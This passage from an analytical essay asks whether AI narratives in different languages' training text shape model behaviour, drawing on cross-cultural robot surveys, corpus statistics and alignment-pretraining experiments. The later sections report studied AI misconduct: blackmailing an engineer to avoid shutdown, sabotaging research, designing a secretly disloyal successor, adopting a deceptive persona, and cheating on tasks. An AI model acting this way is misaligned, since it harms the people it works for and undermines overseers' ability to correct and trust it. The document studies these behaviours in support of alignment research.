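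Kureha finds some support for the first attitude. When Yamagata asked students whether living and non-living things have life or a spirit, more said yes in Japan than in Britain and Ireland. Takahashi asked students in Japan and the United States whether a soul can dwell in a thing, and the Japanese students agreed more often. Quick, automatic reactions differ less than these considered answers to direct questions, since people everywhere tend to see moving shapes on a screen as creatures and to treat computers as if they were people.

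Kureha finds little evidence for the second attitude. He also doubts the history behind it, in which the Japanese lived in harmony with nature and later extended the same affection to machines. The scholar of religion Nakamura Ikuo attributes rites for dead whales, a standard example of this harmony, to fear and awe. Japan's forests survived a crisis of overcutting in the early modern period because the government and villages restricted felling for practical reasons. Kureha argues that factory robots were introduced easily because Japanese firms offered lifetime employment, so workers had less to lose.

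Funerals for robots are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they show what some owners do, not how many people share their feelings. People outside Japan hold them too, as NASA did for a Mars rover.

### What the robot surveys found

*The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (2007) cast more doubt on Japan's reputation for liking robots than any other survey, though its sample was unusual. Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues surveyed 467 people from seven countries. The 14 questionnaire items covered interacting with robots, their influence on society, and the idea of robots with emotions. Answers were on a five-point scale, with higher scores meaning more negative attitudes. On interaction, Americans averaged 1.49, Britons 1.67, Japanese 1.75, Germans 2.10, Chinese 2.17 and Mexicans 3.64.

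This survey is the source of the often repeated finding that Americans were the most positive. But the difference between Americans and Japanese was not statistically significant on any of the three sets of questions. On robots with emotions, the Japanese had the most negative average and the Americans the second most negative. About half of the respondents came from online communities devoted to Aibo, whose members were more positive on every measure. Members made up 63% of the American sample and 60% of the Japanese, but only 38% of the German and 24% of the Mexican, so the order of the countries may partly reflect who answered. The survey gives no good reason to think that Americans like robots more than the Japanese do, though it is evidence against the Japanese liking them much more than Americans do.

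Nomura and colleagues (2008), whose results Kureha summarises, asked university students in Japan, South Korea and the United States what they imagined robots to be like and what robots would do. The Korean and American students had both positive and negative images of robots, while the Japanese students had neither very strongly. One would not expect this from people whose childhood stories had given them a vivid picture of a robot friend.

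MacDorman and colleagues tried to measure attitudes that people may not be willing to state. They gave a questionnaire and implicit association tests to 479 staff at Indiana University in the United States and 237 at Osaka University in Japan. In an implicit association test, people sort words or pictures as fast as they can with two keys. Sorting faster when robots share a key with unpleasant words than when they share one with pleasant words counts as a negative association with robots.

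The Japanese staff had much more experience of robots and gave slightly warmer answers. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer people) to +3 (strongly prefer robots), Japanese men averaged −1.76 and American men −2.23. Men are the fairer comparison because 95% of the Japanese respondents were male. On the implicit test with pleasant and unpleasant words, both nationalities associated pleasant words more with humans, with no difference between them.

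Kureha reports this as no difference on implicit measures, which is too broad, because a second implicit test showed one. It used silhouettes of weapons and harmless objects. Both groups linked weapons with robots more than with humans, but the Americans did so more strongly, even though they had said on the questionnaire that people were more threatening than robots. MacDorman and colleagues suggest that Americans may think first of military robots, because much American funding has gone to defence. They also note that these tests can pick up associations that people have absorbed from their culture but don't agree with. That makes the weapons result more relevant to language models than the warmer questionnaire answers, because a model also learns which things go together in what people write, whether or not the writers believe that robots are dangerous.

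*A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) found the same gap between questionnaires and implicit tests when comparing Japan with another European country, the Netherlands. Japanese respondents were more positive than Dutch ones on a questionnaire, but implicit tests showed no difference. Only 320 of the 669 people recruited finished both parts, and the Japanese dropped out more often, so the sample may not be typical even of those who volunteered. One explanation for the gap is that people want to seem friendlier to robots than they are. Kureha adds that this pressure could be stronger in Japan.

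In *Cultural Differences in Perception and Attitude towards Robots*, Haring, Mougenot and colleagues (2014) compared Japanese and European people's exposure to robots and attitudes towards them. According to Yam and colleagues, the Japanese had met more robots in television and comics than the Europeans had, but fewer in person. The two groups were about equally positive about robots and about equally afraid of them. This is the most direct evidence in these surveys on whether robot stories make people warmer towards robots, and it suggests that they don't, or not noticeably. But the study only compares groups, and having less personal contact with robots may have cancelled out some effect of the stories on the Japanese.

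Humanoid robots may be an exception. Kureha reports that Haring and colleagues' Japanese respondents liked them more than the Europeans did. In *Differences on social acceptance of humanoid robots between Japan and the UK*, Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn (2015) found that British respondents were more negative about them than Japanese respondents were. But Kamide and Arai (2017) found that Americans felt more comfortable with humanoids than the Japanese did. Kanya's (2024) thesis on social robots, *Cultural Variations in Human Agent Interaction*, which also covers Austria, did not confirm Japan's reputation for friendliness towards robots either.

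### The argument that Asia is still different

Yam and colleagues are aware of these results but still think that Asians may accept machines more readily than Westerners. They cite Asia's history, its religions and its greater exposure to machines, both in daily life and in the media. Their argument about media resembles the narrative hypothesis, applied to people. They argue that audiences learn from stories about robots helping humans that acceptance is the right attitude, and learn fear from *The Terminator*, and that negative images have a stronger effect than positive ones.

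Yam and colleagues' better evidence comes from studies that don't compare Japan with America. Li, Rau and Li (2010) found that Germans liked and trusted social robots less than Chinese and Koreans did. In a study by Han and colleagues (2009), Spanish parents were more negative about robot teachers than Korean or Japanese parents, and Korean parents objected least. Yam and colleagues explain both results mainly by familiarity, since social robots and online lessons were more common in Korea. This explanation doesn't depend on animism or on fiction that portrays robots as friendly.

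Other evidence in the article is weaker. Korean doctors view medical AI favourably, for example, but this isn't evidence of a cultural difference unless someone asks doctors elsewhere the same questions. Yam and colleagues concede that the findings are mixed and that most of their proposed mechanisms are untested. They also suggest that where exposure to robots hasn't made people warmer towards them, people may have seen the robots fail. This makes the theory hard to refute, because if exposure can lead to either attitude, knowing that a country has many robots doesn't help to predict what its people think.

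### What people want from AI

Nearly all of this research concerns machines with bodies. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked about AI itself and found much larger differences. They analysed answers to their main survey from 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each respondent read a description of one future AI, such as a system for managing a home, teaching or protecting wildlife, and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for people to control it and to feel a connection with it. Respondents then chose one description of an ideal AI from each of nine pairs, for example one with "little autonomy" or one with autonomy.

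| | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control over AI (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection with AI (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Prefer an AI with autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Prefer an AI with feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Prefer an AI that interacts with people on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

All three groups wanted control. The Chinese respondents wanted it somewhat less than the two American groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. The three groups differed more on connection, and most on the nine choices taken together.

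Ge and colleagues attribute the pattern to how people think of themselves. In an independent model of the self, a person acts on an inert environment. In an interdependent model, the person and the environment influence each other, so an AI that takes the initiative seems less strange. A pilot survey found that Chinese respondents were more inclined than either American group to want the environment to influence the person. Ge and colleagues contrast *Sayonara*, a Japanese film in which a robot reads poems to a dying woman, with darker American films, but did not ask respondents what they had watched.

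The African American results are hard to explain by national stories. African Americans and European Americans answered in the same language and live in the United States, where Hollywood films are made, yet African Americans rated connection with AI higher and were more open to an AI with autonomy. Differences in how people see themselves could produce that result even if both groups know the same robots from fiction.

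The samples were small, and the Chinese respondents were younger, more often male and higher on their country's income scale. The differences in attitudes remained when Ge and colleagues adjusted for these demographic factors and for familiarity with AI. Translation could still have affected the answers, since "control" and "autonomy" may not have quite the same connotations in Chinese. The questions were also about an ideal AI, and people can want a machine to have feelings without expecting it to behave well.

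The Chinese answers don't clearly predict how a model would do on a safety test in Chinese. If Chinese text reflected them, it might contain more AI characters that people are close to, and also more that act without waiting for permission. A model that had learned from such text could be kinder in Chinese but also more willing to take decisions away from people.

Larger surveys of trust in AI show a different divide, between emerging and advanced economies. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems. The figure was 57% in emerging economies, which include China, India, Brazil and Nigeria, and 39% in advanced ones, which include Japan and the United States. Each group contains countries with quite different storytelling traditions, so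 hopes for economic growth may explain the gap better than robots in fiction do. China and Japan, which theories about "the East" tend to treat together, are in different groups.

### A reputation as a source of text

Japanese fiction does have friendly robots, but the surveys do not show that they have made Japanese people much fonder of robots than people elsewhere are. A country's stories and attitudes are therefore poor guides to each other. A training corpus contains both, along with much writing about what the country is supposed to be like.

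That last kind of writing may be common. MacDorman and colleagues note that the Japanese see themselves collectively as a robot-friendly culture. In earlier interviews, Japanese researchers had often named Shinto animism as a reason for the country's acceptance of robots, but none admitted to believing in it. Kureha quotes several roboticists who make the same argument in popular books. One of them, Shuro Nakajima, begins by acknowledging that others have made it many times. Gray cites scholars who trace how companies, government and researchers built this image of a national robot culture. She takes the roboticists' claims more seriously, as part of how they work and justify what they make.

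A language model trained on such passages could learn that Japanese people regard robots as companions, but it might not behave more like a companion itself when someone addresses it in Japanese. It could also learn the stereotype without any Japanese text, from articles like the one whose English headline Yam and colleagues quote, "Why Japanese Love Robots (And Americans Fear Them)".

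## What training text in different languages contains

Fiction probably makes up only a small part of the text about AI that a language model is trained on. Open training corpora consist mostly of web pages. In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) labelled the pages of their corpus by type in 104 languages. The most common type was narrative, especially news reports, but in the larger European languages, pages meant to sell something were about as common or more common.

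### From web pages to a corpus

Builders of open corpora usually start from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that regularly downloads part of the web and shares the copies for free. Its June 2026 archive holds 2.10 billion pages. The crawler respects websites' opt-outs and is designed to avoid overloading their servers, so the most important sites tend to be underrepresented, as Common Crawl acknowledges. A newspaper or fan-fiction archive that most speakers of a language know could be largely missing.

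In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) turned 96 of these crawls, from 2013 to April 2024, into a corpus of every language except English. They first dropped adult sites and extracted the main text from each page. A classifier then predicted each document's language from short sequences of letters, and they discarded documents with confidence scores that were too low. Next they kept one document from each cluster of near-duplicates. Finally, they applied rules to remove junk, such as text with many repeated lines, few common words or many lines that don't end in punctuation. They set many of the thresholds separately for each language. Tested one at a time, the three groups of rules they chose removed about 40%, 47% and 26% of the data on average.

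Each of these steps could change how a corpus portrays AI, although none of them concerns AI directly. If 300 websites copy a news agency's story about a dangerous robot, deduplication leaves one copy. Penedo and colleagues then repeated some documents up to ten times, favouring those whose number of copies before deduplication was associated with good quality. The rule about punctuation might remove chat logs and film scripts, which contain much of what AI characters say.

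Language identification fails mainly for languages with little text. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label web text in 109 languages and tested eight identification systems on it. Common Crawl reports that the best system scored only 60 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed text and wrong labels. But when Oepen and colleagues had fluent speakers check samples of their corpus, at most about 2% of the Chinese documents, 1% of the Japanese and 4% of the Hindi were in the wrong language.

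The subject matter of the text is a more serious problem for most of the world's languages. Of the 1,868 combinations of language and script in FineWeb2, 70% get more than half of their documents from Wikipedia or sites related to the Bible. A model can learn very little about local ideas of AI from such documents.

### How much of each language survives

About two-fifths of the pages in Common Crawl are mainly in English. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) gives the share as 41.06% in a crawl from March 2026, and *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) gives 40.58% for July. These figures count each page once, under its main language, regardless of length.

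Other ways of measuring the web give quite different figures. W3Techs, in *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, counts websites and puts English at 49.6% and Hindi below 0.1% in February 2026. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates in *WWW State of Multilingualism* that English makes up 20% of the whole web, Chinese 19% and Hindi 3.8%. If OBDILCI's estimates are closer to the truth, a lot of Chinese and Hindi writing about AI is online but missing from the corpora that researchers can inspect.

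The table compares what is available in four languages. The last column comes from *Infini-News* (2026), a searchable index of 1.36 billion news articles that Common Crawl collected between August 2016 and April 2026.

| Language | Common Crawl pages, March 2026 | FineWeb2 documents | FineWeb2 words | News articles in Infini-News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06% | Separate corpus | Separate corpus | 507 million |
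| Japanese | 5.72% | 400 million | 331 billion | 18 million |
| Chinese | 4.99% | 636 million | 544 billion | 16 million |
| Hindi | Not given | 22 million | 11 billion | 20 million |

Japanese has 18 times as many documents as Hindi in FineWeb2 but slightly fewer news articles in Infini-News. The two collections use different crawls and filters, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Hindi web text leans heavily towards news. If a model behaves differently in Japanese and Hindi, one reason could be that a larger share of its Hindi training text is journalism.

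The share of English in a finished corpus also depends on who builds it. Oepen and colleagues found that English makes up 35% of the tokens in HPLT 2.0, 38% in Google's MADLAD-400, 55% in HPLT 3.0 and 78% in FineWeb2 combined with FineWeb, its English counterpart. Yet only about 40% of the documents that Penedo and colleagues started from when building FineWeb2 were in English. Deduplication probably explains much of the increase, because FineWeb was deduplicated only within each crawl and FineWeb2 across all crawls. An English article about AI that stayed online for years could therefore appear in the combined corpus dozens of times, and a similar Japanese article only once unless it was deliberately repeated.

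### Translated text and borrowed subjects

A corpus with plenty of Japanese or French text may still contain a lot that was translated from another language. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) estimated how much in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*. They took pairs of matching sentences in different languages, which an earlier project had found in web crawls from 2017 to 2020, and merged them into groups. For example, an English sentence with a French and a Spanish version became a group of three. The resulting collection had 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

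About 17.5% of distinct French sentences and 9.4% of English ones had at least one translation elsewhere on the web. These figures include originals, because matching sentences across languages doesn't establish which version came first, and they don't separate human from machine translation. The evidence for machine translation is that translations in groups of eight or more languages averaged 6.2 points lower on an automatic quality scale than those in groups of two. This would be expected if people translate carefully into one language and software translates cheaply into many.

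Such large groups are most common in languages with little text. The average group size was 4.0 for the ten languages with the most data and 8.6 for the ten with the least. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large fraction of all web text in the smaller languages, though they do not give a single percentage. Their data end in February 2020, so the fraction may be quite different now.

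Writing about AI may be less affected than other writing. Linguists sorted 10,000 of the English sentences by topic. Books and entertainment, news, and computers, which presumably include most discussion of AI, together fell from 23.9% of sentences in groups of two to 18.4% of those in groups of eight or more, while conversation and opinion rose from 22.5% to 40.1%. When the researchers looked up a sample of the conversation and opinion sentences, most came from undemanding articles on topics such as deciding to be happy.

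Oepen and colleagues give more recent but less specific figures. Their inspectors marked text as unnatural if it was obvious machine translation, a list of search keywords or mostly boilerplate. The estimated share of unnatural text was 13–23% for Japanese, 2–8% for Chinese, 1–6% for Hindi and 0–5% for English. However, one Czech inspector marked 34% of documents as unnatural and another only 1%, so the variation between languages may partly reflect how different inspectors judged the text.

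Some developers deliberately add machine-translated text to training data. Oepen and colleagues translated about 128 billion tokens of English web text into 36 languages, nearly all of them European, and published the result as training material. The translations total about 3.3 trillion tokens, an average of about 92 billion per language. Their corpus has only 73 billion tokens of Finnish from the web. If a model were trained on both, its Finnish training data could contain more translated text than original text, and the stories about AI in the translated part would come from English.

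Text that isn't translated can also be about AI from another country, whether fictional or real. A translation detector would not flag a Japanese review of *The Terminator*, a fan page about it or a news report on an American AI company. Hollywood films are watched in many countries, so there must be many such pages.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages in other languages. If AI assistants describe themselves similarly in every language, this text will make newer corpora more alike across languages.

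### A measurement that nobody seems to have made

A first search found no study that measures how training corpora in different languages portray AI. The claim that models are trained on different accounts of AI in Japanese and English therefore rests on critics' readings of selected works and on surveys of people. The narrative hypothesis lacks this evidence, but researchers should be able to collect it. FineWeb2 and Infini-News are available to them. Waight and colleagues have already matched state media to text in CulturaX, another open multilingual corpus, and Tice and colleagues have removed writing about AI from an English one.

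A researcher would begin by having native speakers write a list of search terms for each language. Direct translations would not be enough because, for example, the usual Chinese word for "robot" also covers chatbots and factory arms. Each list would also need to include the names of well-known AI characters, because a page about Doraemon may never use a word for AI. The researcher would then draw the same number of matching documents at random from each language.

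The next task is to label each document's origin. Thompson and colleagues' data make it possible to search for matching sentences in English, which would find some translations, and readers could look for others. Documents that are not translations but discuss foreign films or companies need a separate label.

Two native speakers would then read each document independently and decide whether an AI does anything in it, since many articles about AI are about share prices or chip factories. If so, they would record whether the AI helps, obeys, refuses, deceives, harms people or takes control. They would also record whether the writer approves, because a story may present a machine's lie as wicked or as clever. Each document needs two readers because readers can disagree, as the Czech inspectors did. The readers in different languages would also have to practise on the same translated examples.

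In an example with invented numbers, a researcher samples 1,000 documents that mention AI in each language. An AI acts in 300 of the English documents and 250 of the Japanese ones.

| Invented example | Documents in which an AI acts | AI harms people | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, all | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| Japanese, translated from English | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Japanese, original but about American works | 50 | 20 | 40% |
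| Japanese, all other | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| Japanese, all | 250 | 75 | 30% |

The gap between English and purely local Japanese writing is 25 percentage points, but the gap between the two sets of text that a model would read is only 10. If borrowed material has the same rate of harm as English text, the relation is

gap in the corpus = (1 − s) × gap in local writing

where s is the share of borrowed material among the documents in which an AI acts. Here s is 150/250, or 0.6, and 0.4 × 25 = 10. A critic who compared only local works would be right about Japanese culture and still overestimate the difference in the training text by a factor of two and a half.

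With samples of this size, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so a real study would probably need several thousand documents per language. It should also weight documents by length and by how often the corpus repeats them. Comparing rates may not be enough, because the total number of harmful AI characters in its training text might influence a model. English would have far more of these characters than Japanese even if the rates were equal.

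### Asking models for stories

An easier approach is to ask a model to write stories about AI in several languages and compare them. Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, built a collection that shows how this could work, though only in English. They asked 12 models for a children's fairy tale about two animals, such as a turtle and a hedgehog, that was secretly a metaphor for a topic. The topics included the coexistence of humans and AI and the model's own situation. Each model received every combination of 21 animal pairs, six topics and three personas, for a total of 4,536 requests.

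One persona was the model's default. The other two were versions of Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft released in Bing in 2023, which became famous for its unusual relationship with people. One version used Bing's original instructions and the other only the sentence "You are Sydney". Later models can imitate Sydney because its conversations spread through blogs and newspapers into their training data. Milička and Bednářová noticed some patterns that appeared across models and personas. For example, when a story included an octopus, the AI tended to be the octopus. They left most of the comparison to others, including whether the AI in the stories is subordinate to the humans, and suggested using their code to build similar collections in other languages.

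Even if someone did so and found the Japanese stories gentler, that would be weak evidence about Japanese training text. Post-training affects what a model will write. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly half of the requests that came with Bing's original instructions, and if a model refused more often in one language, the stories it did write in that language would be a skewed sample. A request for a Japanese fairy tale may also lead a model to reproduce the stereotype of the friendly Japanese robot.

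Using a model's own stories to explain its behaviour also risks circularity. If a model writes about gentler machines in Japanese and also behaves more gently in Japanese, the stories may not explain the behaviour, because both could have the same cause, such as a politer style of writing. Base models would be better subjects because post-training has not affected what they write. But cross-lingual transfer could make a base model's stories similar across languages even if the training corpora differ.

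## Experiments that change the training text

Researchers can test more directly whether AI narratives affect a model by changing the narratives in its training text. If two models differ only in their training text about AI, any clear difference in behaviour probably comes from that text. Tice and colleagues did this with English text about AI, and their results support the claim that models learn from portrayals of AI. Waight and colleagues did something similar with Chinese state media, and also compared what commercial models write in different languages. Their results support the claim that the prompt language affects which training text a model draws on. No published experiment seems to have tested both claims with the same text.

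### Four models with different reading

Tice and colleagues compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each one on 500 billion tokens of English web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality text in a final stage called midtraining. The unfiltered model was trained on the web text unchanged. For the filtered model, they used a blocklist to remove documents about AI and documents that mention intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000, in a negative tone. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating other documents.

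The other two models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI chooses badly in one model's documents and well in the other's, and the documents explain why it did not take the other option. Language models wrote almost 15 million of these documents as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plot summaries.

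For example, the test's question about designing a successor is based on a passage in *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future, in which an AI called Agent-4 works out how to make the next system loyal to itself. The prompt tells the model that it is an AI and gives it two options. Option A is to design a faithful successor, with a warning that the model's own preferences may not survive. Option B is to design a secretly disloyal one. The prompt ends with an open bracket, and the model supplies the letter. Because small models often favour one letter whatever the question, the researchers used four wordings and both orders of the options.

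The researchers generated the synthetic documents from the test questions. For each of 2,671 questions that came from articles and similar sources, they generated about 2,800 documents showing good AI behaviour and as many showing bad behaviour, all in situations like the one in the question. They generated none for another 1,503 questions, which came from textbook chapters, so the textbook questions are the better check on whether a model learned something general.

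The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned option. The last two columns are for the same models after post-training, with a prompt that says only that the model is an AI assistant.

| Model | Articles, base model | Textbooks, base model | Articles, after post-training | Textbooks, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
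| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. Bad examples raised the rate slightly on the article questions and not at all on the others. Tice and colleagues point out that in many of the good documents the AI considers the misaligned action and then rejects it, whereas the filtered model's training text contained almost nothing about AI in such situations. If the same holds in other languages, the number of AI characters who resist temptation may matter more than the number of villains, and stories about friendly robots that never face a difficult choice might have little effect.

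The filtered model's result comes closest to testing the effect of what people actually write about AI. Removing that text lowered the rate by 14 percentage points on one set of questions and 18 on the other, so ordinary web text about AI seems to lead a base model to make worse choices. But the unfiltered model's 45% is close to the 50% that guessing would give, so that figure alone does not show that the model expects an AI to misbehave. Filtering also did not improve behaviour generally, since the filtered base model scored higher than the unfiltered one on traits such as psychopathy in a personality test. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had learned little about how an AI behaves and was answering closer to chance.

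### What post-training changed

All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The model with good examples still did best, although it got slightly worse. When the prompt also asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, that model chose the misaligned option on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

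Surprisingly, the model trained with bad examples was the worst of the four before post-training but ended up behaving better than both the unfiltered and the filtered models. Tice and colleagues cite earlier research which suggests that a model with plenty of early exposure to bad behaviour represents it more distinctly, making it easier for post-training to suppress. This may be only part of the explanation, because the model had already begun to choose better early in midtraining, when its training text still contained bad examples at the same rate. The researchers have no clear explanation for that early improvement.

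Timing made a large difference. In further experiments, Tice and colleagues added the bad examples only during midtraining, or in a short extra stage after it. The base models chose the misaligned option on 67% and 74% of the article questions, respectively. After post-training, both still chose it about 47% of the time, more often than the unfiltered model did. Good examples also worked when added late.

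Stories about AI are mixed in with other text on the web, so models are trained on them throughout pretraining. This resembles the experimental condition in which bad examples ended up doing no harm. A language full of frightening stories about AI might therefore not produce a worse-behaved assistant, if post-training works equally well in that language.

### Plot summaries and novels

Tice and colleagues describe most of their synthetic documents as short and dense, containing little except how an AI behaves in a particular situation, which makes them unlike a novel or a comic. They also tried fiction. One collection had 5,219 texts based on out-of-copyright stories, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion added. Another had 28,872 stories about a virtuous being identified only by a special symbol. They used each collection in the midtraining of a model previously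 trained on filtered text.

The rewritten classics and the stories about the virtuous being both did much worse than the targeted documents, even though the classics came to about 880 million tokens and the targeted documents to about 500 million. The stories about the virtuous being helped somewhat when the prompt identified the model as that being. Tice and colleagues suggest that a novel is mostly about scenery, plot and other characters, and that a small model may not be able to apply a lesson from everyday life to a decision about deceiving its developers. The targeted documents also closely resembled the test. These results count against the simplest version of the narrative hypothesis, because a national tradition of robot stories is more like the rewritten *Huckleberry Finn* than like the targeted documents.

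The experiments have other limits. The models chose between two written options, which is very different from using tools for hours on a task, though models of this size could not do such a task anyway. The researchers could afford only one training run per condition, so they don't know how much the results would vary by chance. They did not use the reasoning training that is now standard, and they trained all the models on English text.

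Tice and colleagues also gave the article questions to two models of about the same size from other developers. With the AI assistant prompt, Llama-2 7B chose the misaligned option 30% of the time and OLMo-3 7B chose it 14% of the time, nearly as low a rate as that of the model with added good examples. Developers' usual choices about data and post-training can evidently matter about as much as adding 1% synthetic text about AI.

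### Larger models and other methods

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a partial replication with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good documents and another on 230,000 of the bad ones. A third copy skipped this step. All three then had reasoning training on mathematics, code and questions, but no safety training, which might have hidden the effect.

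On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller and all three did well. On tests less like those questions, the pattern mostly disappeared. The model trained on good documents and the model trained on bad ones scored about the same on five of seven chat tests. On one of the other two, the model trained on good documents was less willing to blackmail someone, and on the other, the model trained on bad documents showed more concern for human well-being. Both matched or beat the model trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, for example by writing code to pass impossible tests, their average scores did not differ significantly.

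OpenAI's researchers hypothesize that documents about either good or bad AI make alignment a more prominent topic for the model, which helps it learn good conduct in later training. If they are right, how much people write in a language about how AI should behave could matter more than whether the AI in those texts is good or bad. English might then have an advantage, because it has many stories and essays about AI takeover. The researchers also note that they used a small amount of text, late in training, and that earlier exposure might have had a more lasting effect.

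*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* supports that last possibility. The researchers inserted short first-person comments, based on a written set of values, into about 10% of the documents used to train a 3-billion-parameter model. The model made fewer risky choices in dilemmas that an AI might face when the comments appeared from the start of pretraining, but not when they appeared only at the end. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model to 19 in this one. However, late comments made the model at least as resistant to jailbreaks as early ones did.

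Tice and colleagues found that text added late in training gave most of the benefit, so the two projects' results conflict on timing. The projects also used different material, since the inserted comments show a character expressing its values and are not stories about what AI systems do. Still, the split between dilemmas and jailbreaks suggests that text spread throughout pretraining may affect a model's propensities more than its refusals.

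In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a specification of the model's values before the usual fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. Background text can thus affect what a model learns from later fine-tuning, as well as how it behaves without that fine-tuning.

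### What developers have said about science fiction

Anthropic has made the most direct statement by a developer that fictional AI affected one of its models. The company had tested models in a made-up scenario in which an AI learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and models from other companies often blackmailed the engineer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations. Post-training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training might have had a bad side effect, or safety training might have left a gap in which the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

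They favour the third explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat without tools, so it did not prepare the model for acting on its own inside a company's email system. They think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and followed its expectations of how an AI would act in one, which it "most likely learned" from science fiction. Anthropic was less cautious in a social media post reproduced by Dataconomy, saying it believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". It added that post-training had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. News coverage narrowed this to fiction, as in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), but internet text that portrays AI as evil also includes news, essays and safety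 research.

In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had improved the Claude character, and that the model predicted worse behavior from other AI characters.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on new stories in which an AI acts in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the values it wants Claude to have. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories significantly reduced misconduct in the test scenarios. A larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, the researchers added about 12,000 stories that narrate an AI's thoughts as it sets boundaries or stays calm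 in a difficult conversation, and misconduct fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The improvements from the documents about the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning.

These results show that good stories can improve a model's behaviour, which Tice and colleagues had failed to show with fiction. Anthropic's stories may have worked because larger models learn more from a story, or because they explain the character's reasons at length. But the results don't show that bad stories caused the blackmail. To test that, Anthropic would have to remove such text from the corpus, retrain the model and see whether it still resorted to blackmail. Anthropic also tried a quite different remedy, training the model on only 3 million tokens of conversations in which it advises a human user about an ethical dilemma. The model then almost never misbehaved in the test scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues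 acknowledge that they don't know which features of the stories matter, and that any stories about kind and ethical AI might be enough.

Anthropic's published assessment of Claude 4, according to Transformer, describes an earlier case with a more specific likely source. During training, the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own research, probably because it had learned from publicly released transcripts of the experiments. Anthropic had to take additional steps to remove the behaviour. The transcripts are AI narratives but not science fiction, so a survey of a country's novels and films would miss them.

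In their replication, OpenAI's researchers are more tentative about causes, writing that discussions of AI risk and depictions of malicious AI "could shape" what AI agents expect of themselves. Neither company reports results from these experiments by language.

### Reasons to doubt that stories matter much

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* responds to readers who feared that the group's scenario *AI 2027* might teach future systems to rebel. It argues that post-training affects a model's values far more than pretraining does. For example, Claude seems to care about animal welfare as many people at Anthropic do, although most writers on the internet care less about it and most fictional robots care about other things. The group expects post-training's relative influence to grow as companies use a larger share of their computing power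 to train models to solve problems.

AI Futures Project also discusses a 2025 Anthropic experiment. Researchers trained Claude on invented documents about Claude often cheating at tasks to get a higher score, and the model did cheat more. Even fairly simple post-training on behaviour then removed most of the effect. The group concludes that text has such an effect only when it is unusually prominent and little later training counteracts it.

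It published this argument before Tice and colleagues' study, in which differences between models did survive post-training. That post-training was not aimed at deception or power-seeking, so the study doesn't refute the argument. Both could be right if, as Kutasov and colleagues' account of the blackmail test suggests, thorough post-training outweighs the stories but the stories still matter in situations it does not cover. Safety training in languages other than English may cover fewer situations. If so, AI narratives would have more influence in those languages, but their influence would also be harder to distinguish from the effects of less thorough post-training.

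AI Futures Project says that one more story is "a drop in the ocean", because models learn from thousands of stories about good and bad AI and millions about good and bad people. Any single famous character, including Atom or the Terminator, is also a small part of the training text. Everything that people write about AI in a language makes up a larger share. Tice and colleagues' broad filter caught more than 9% of their pretraining data.

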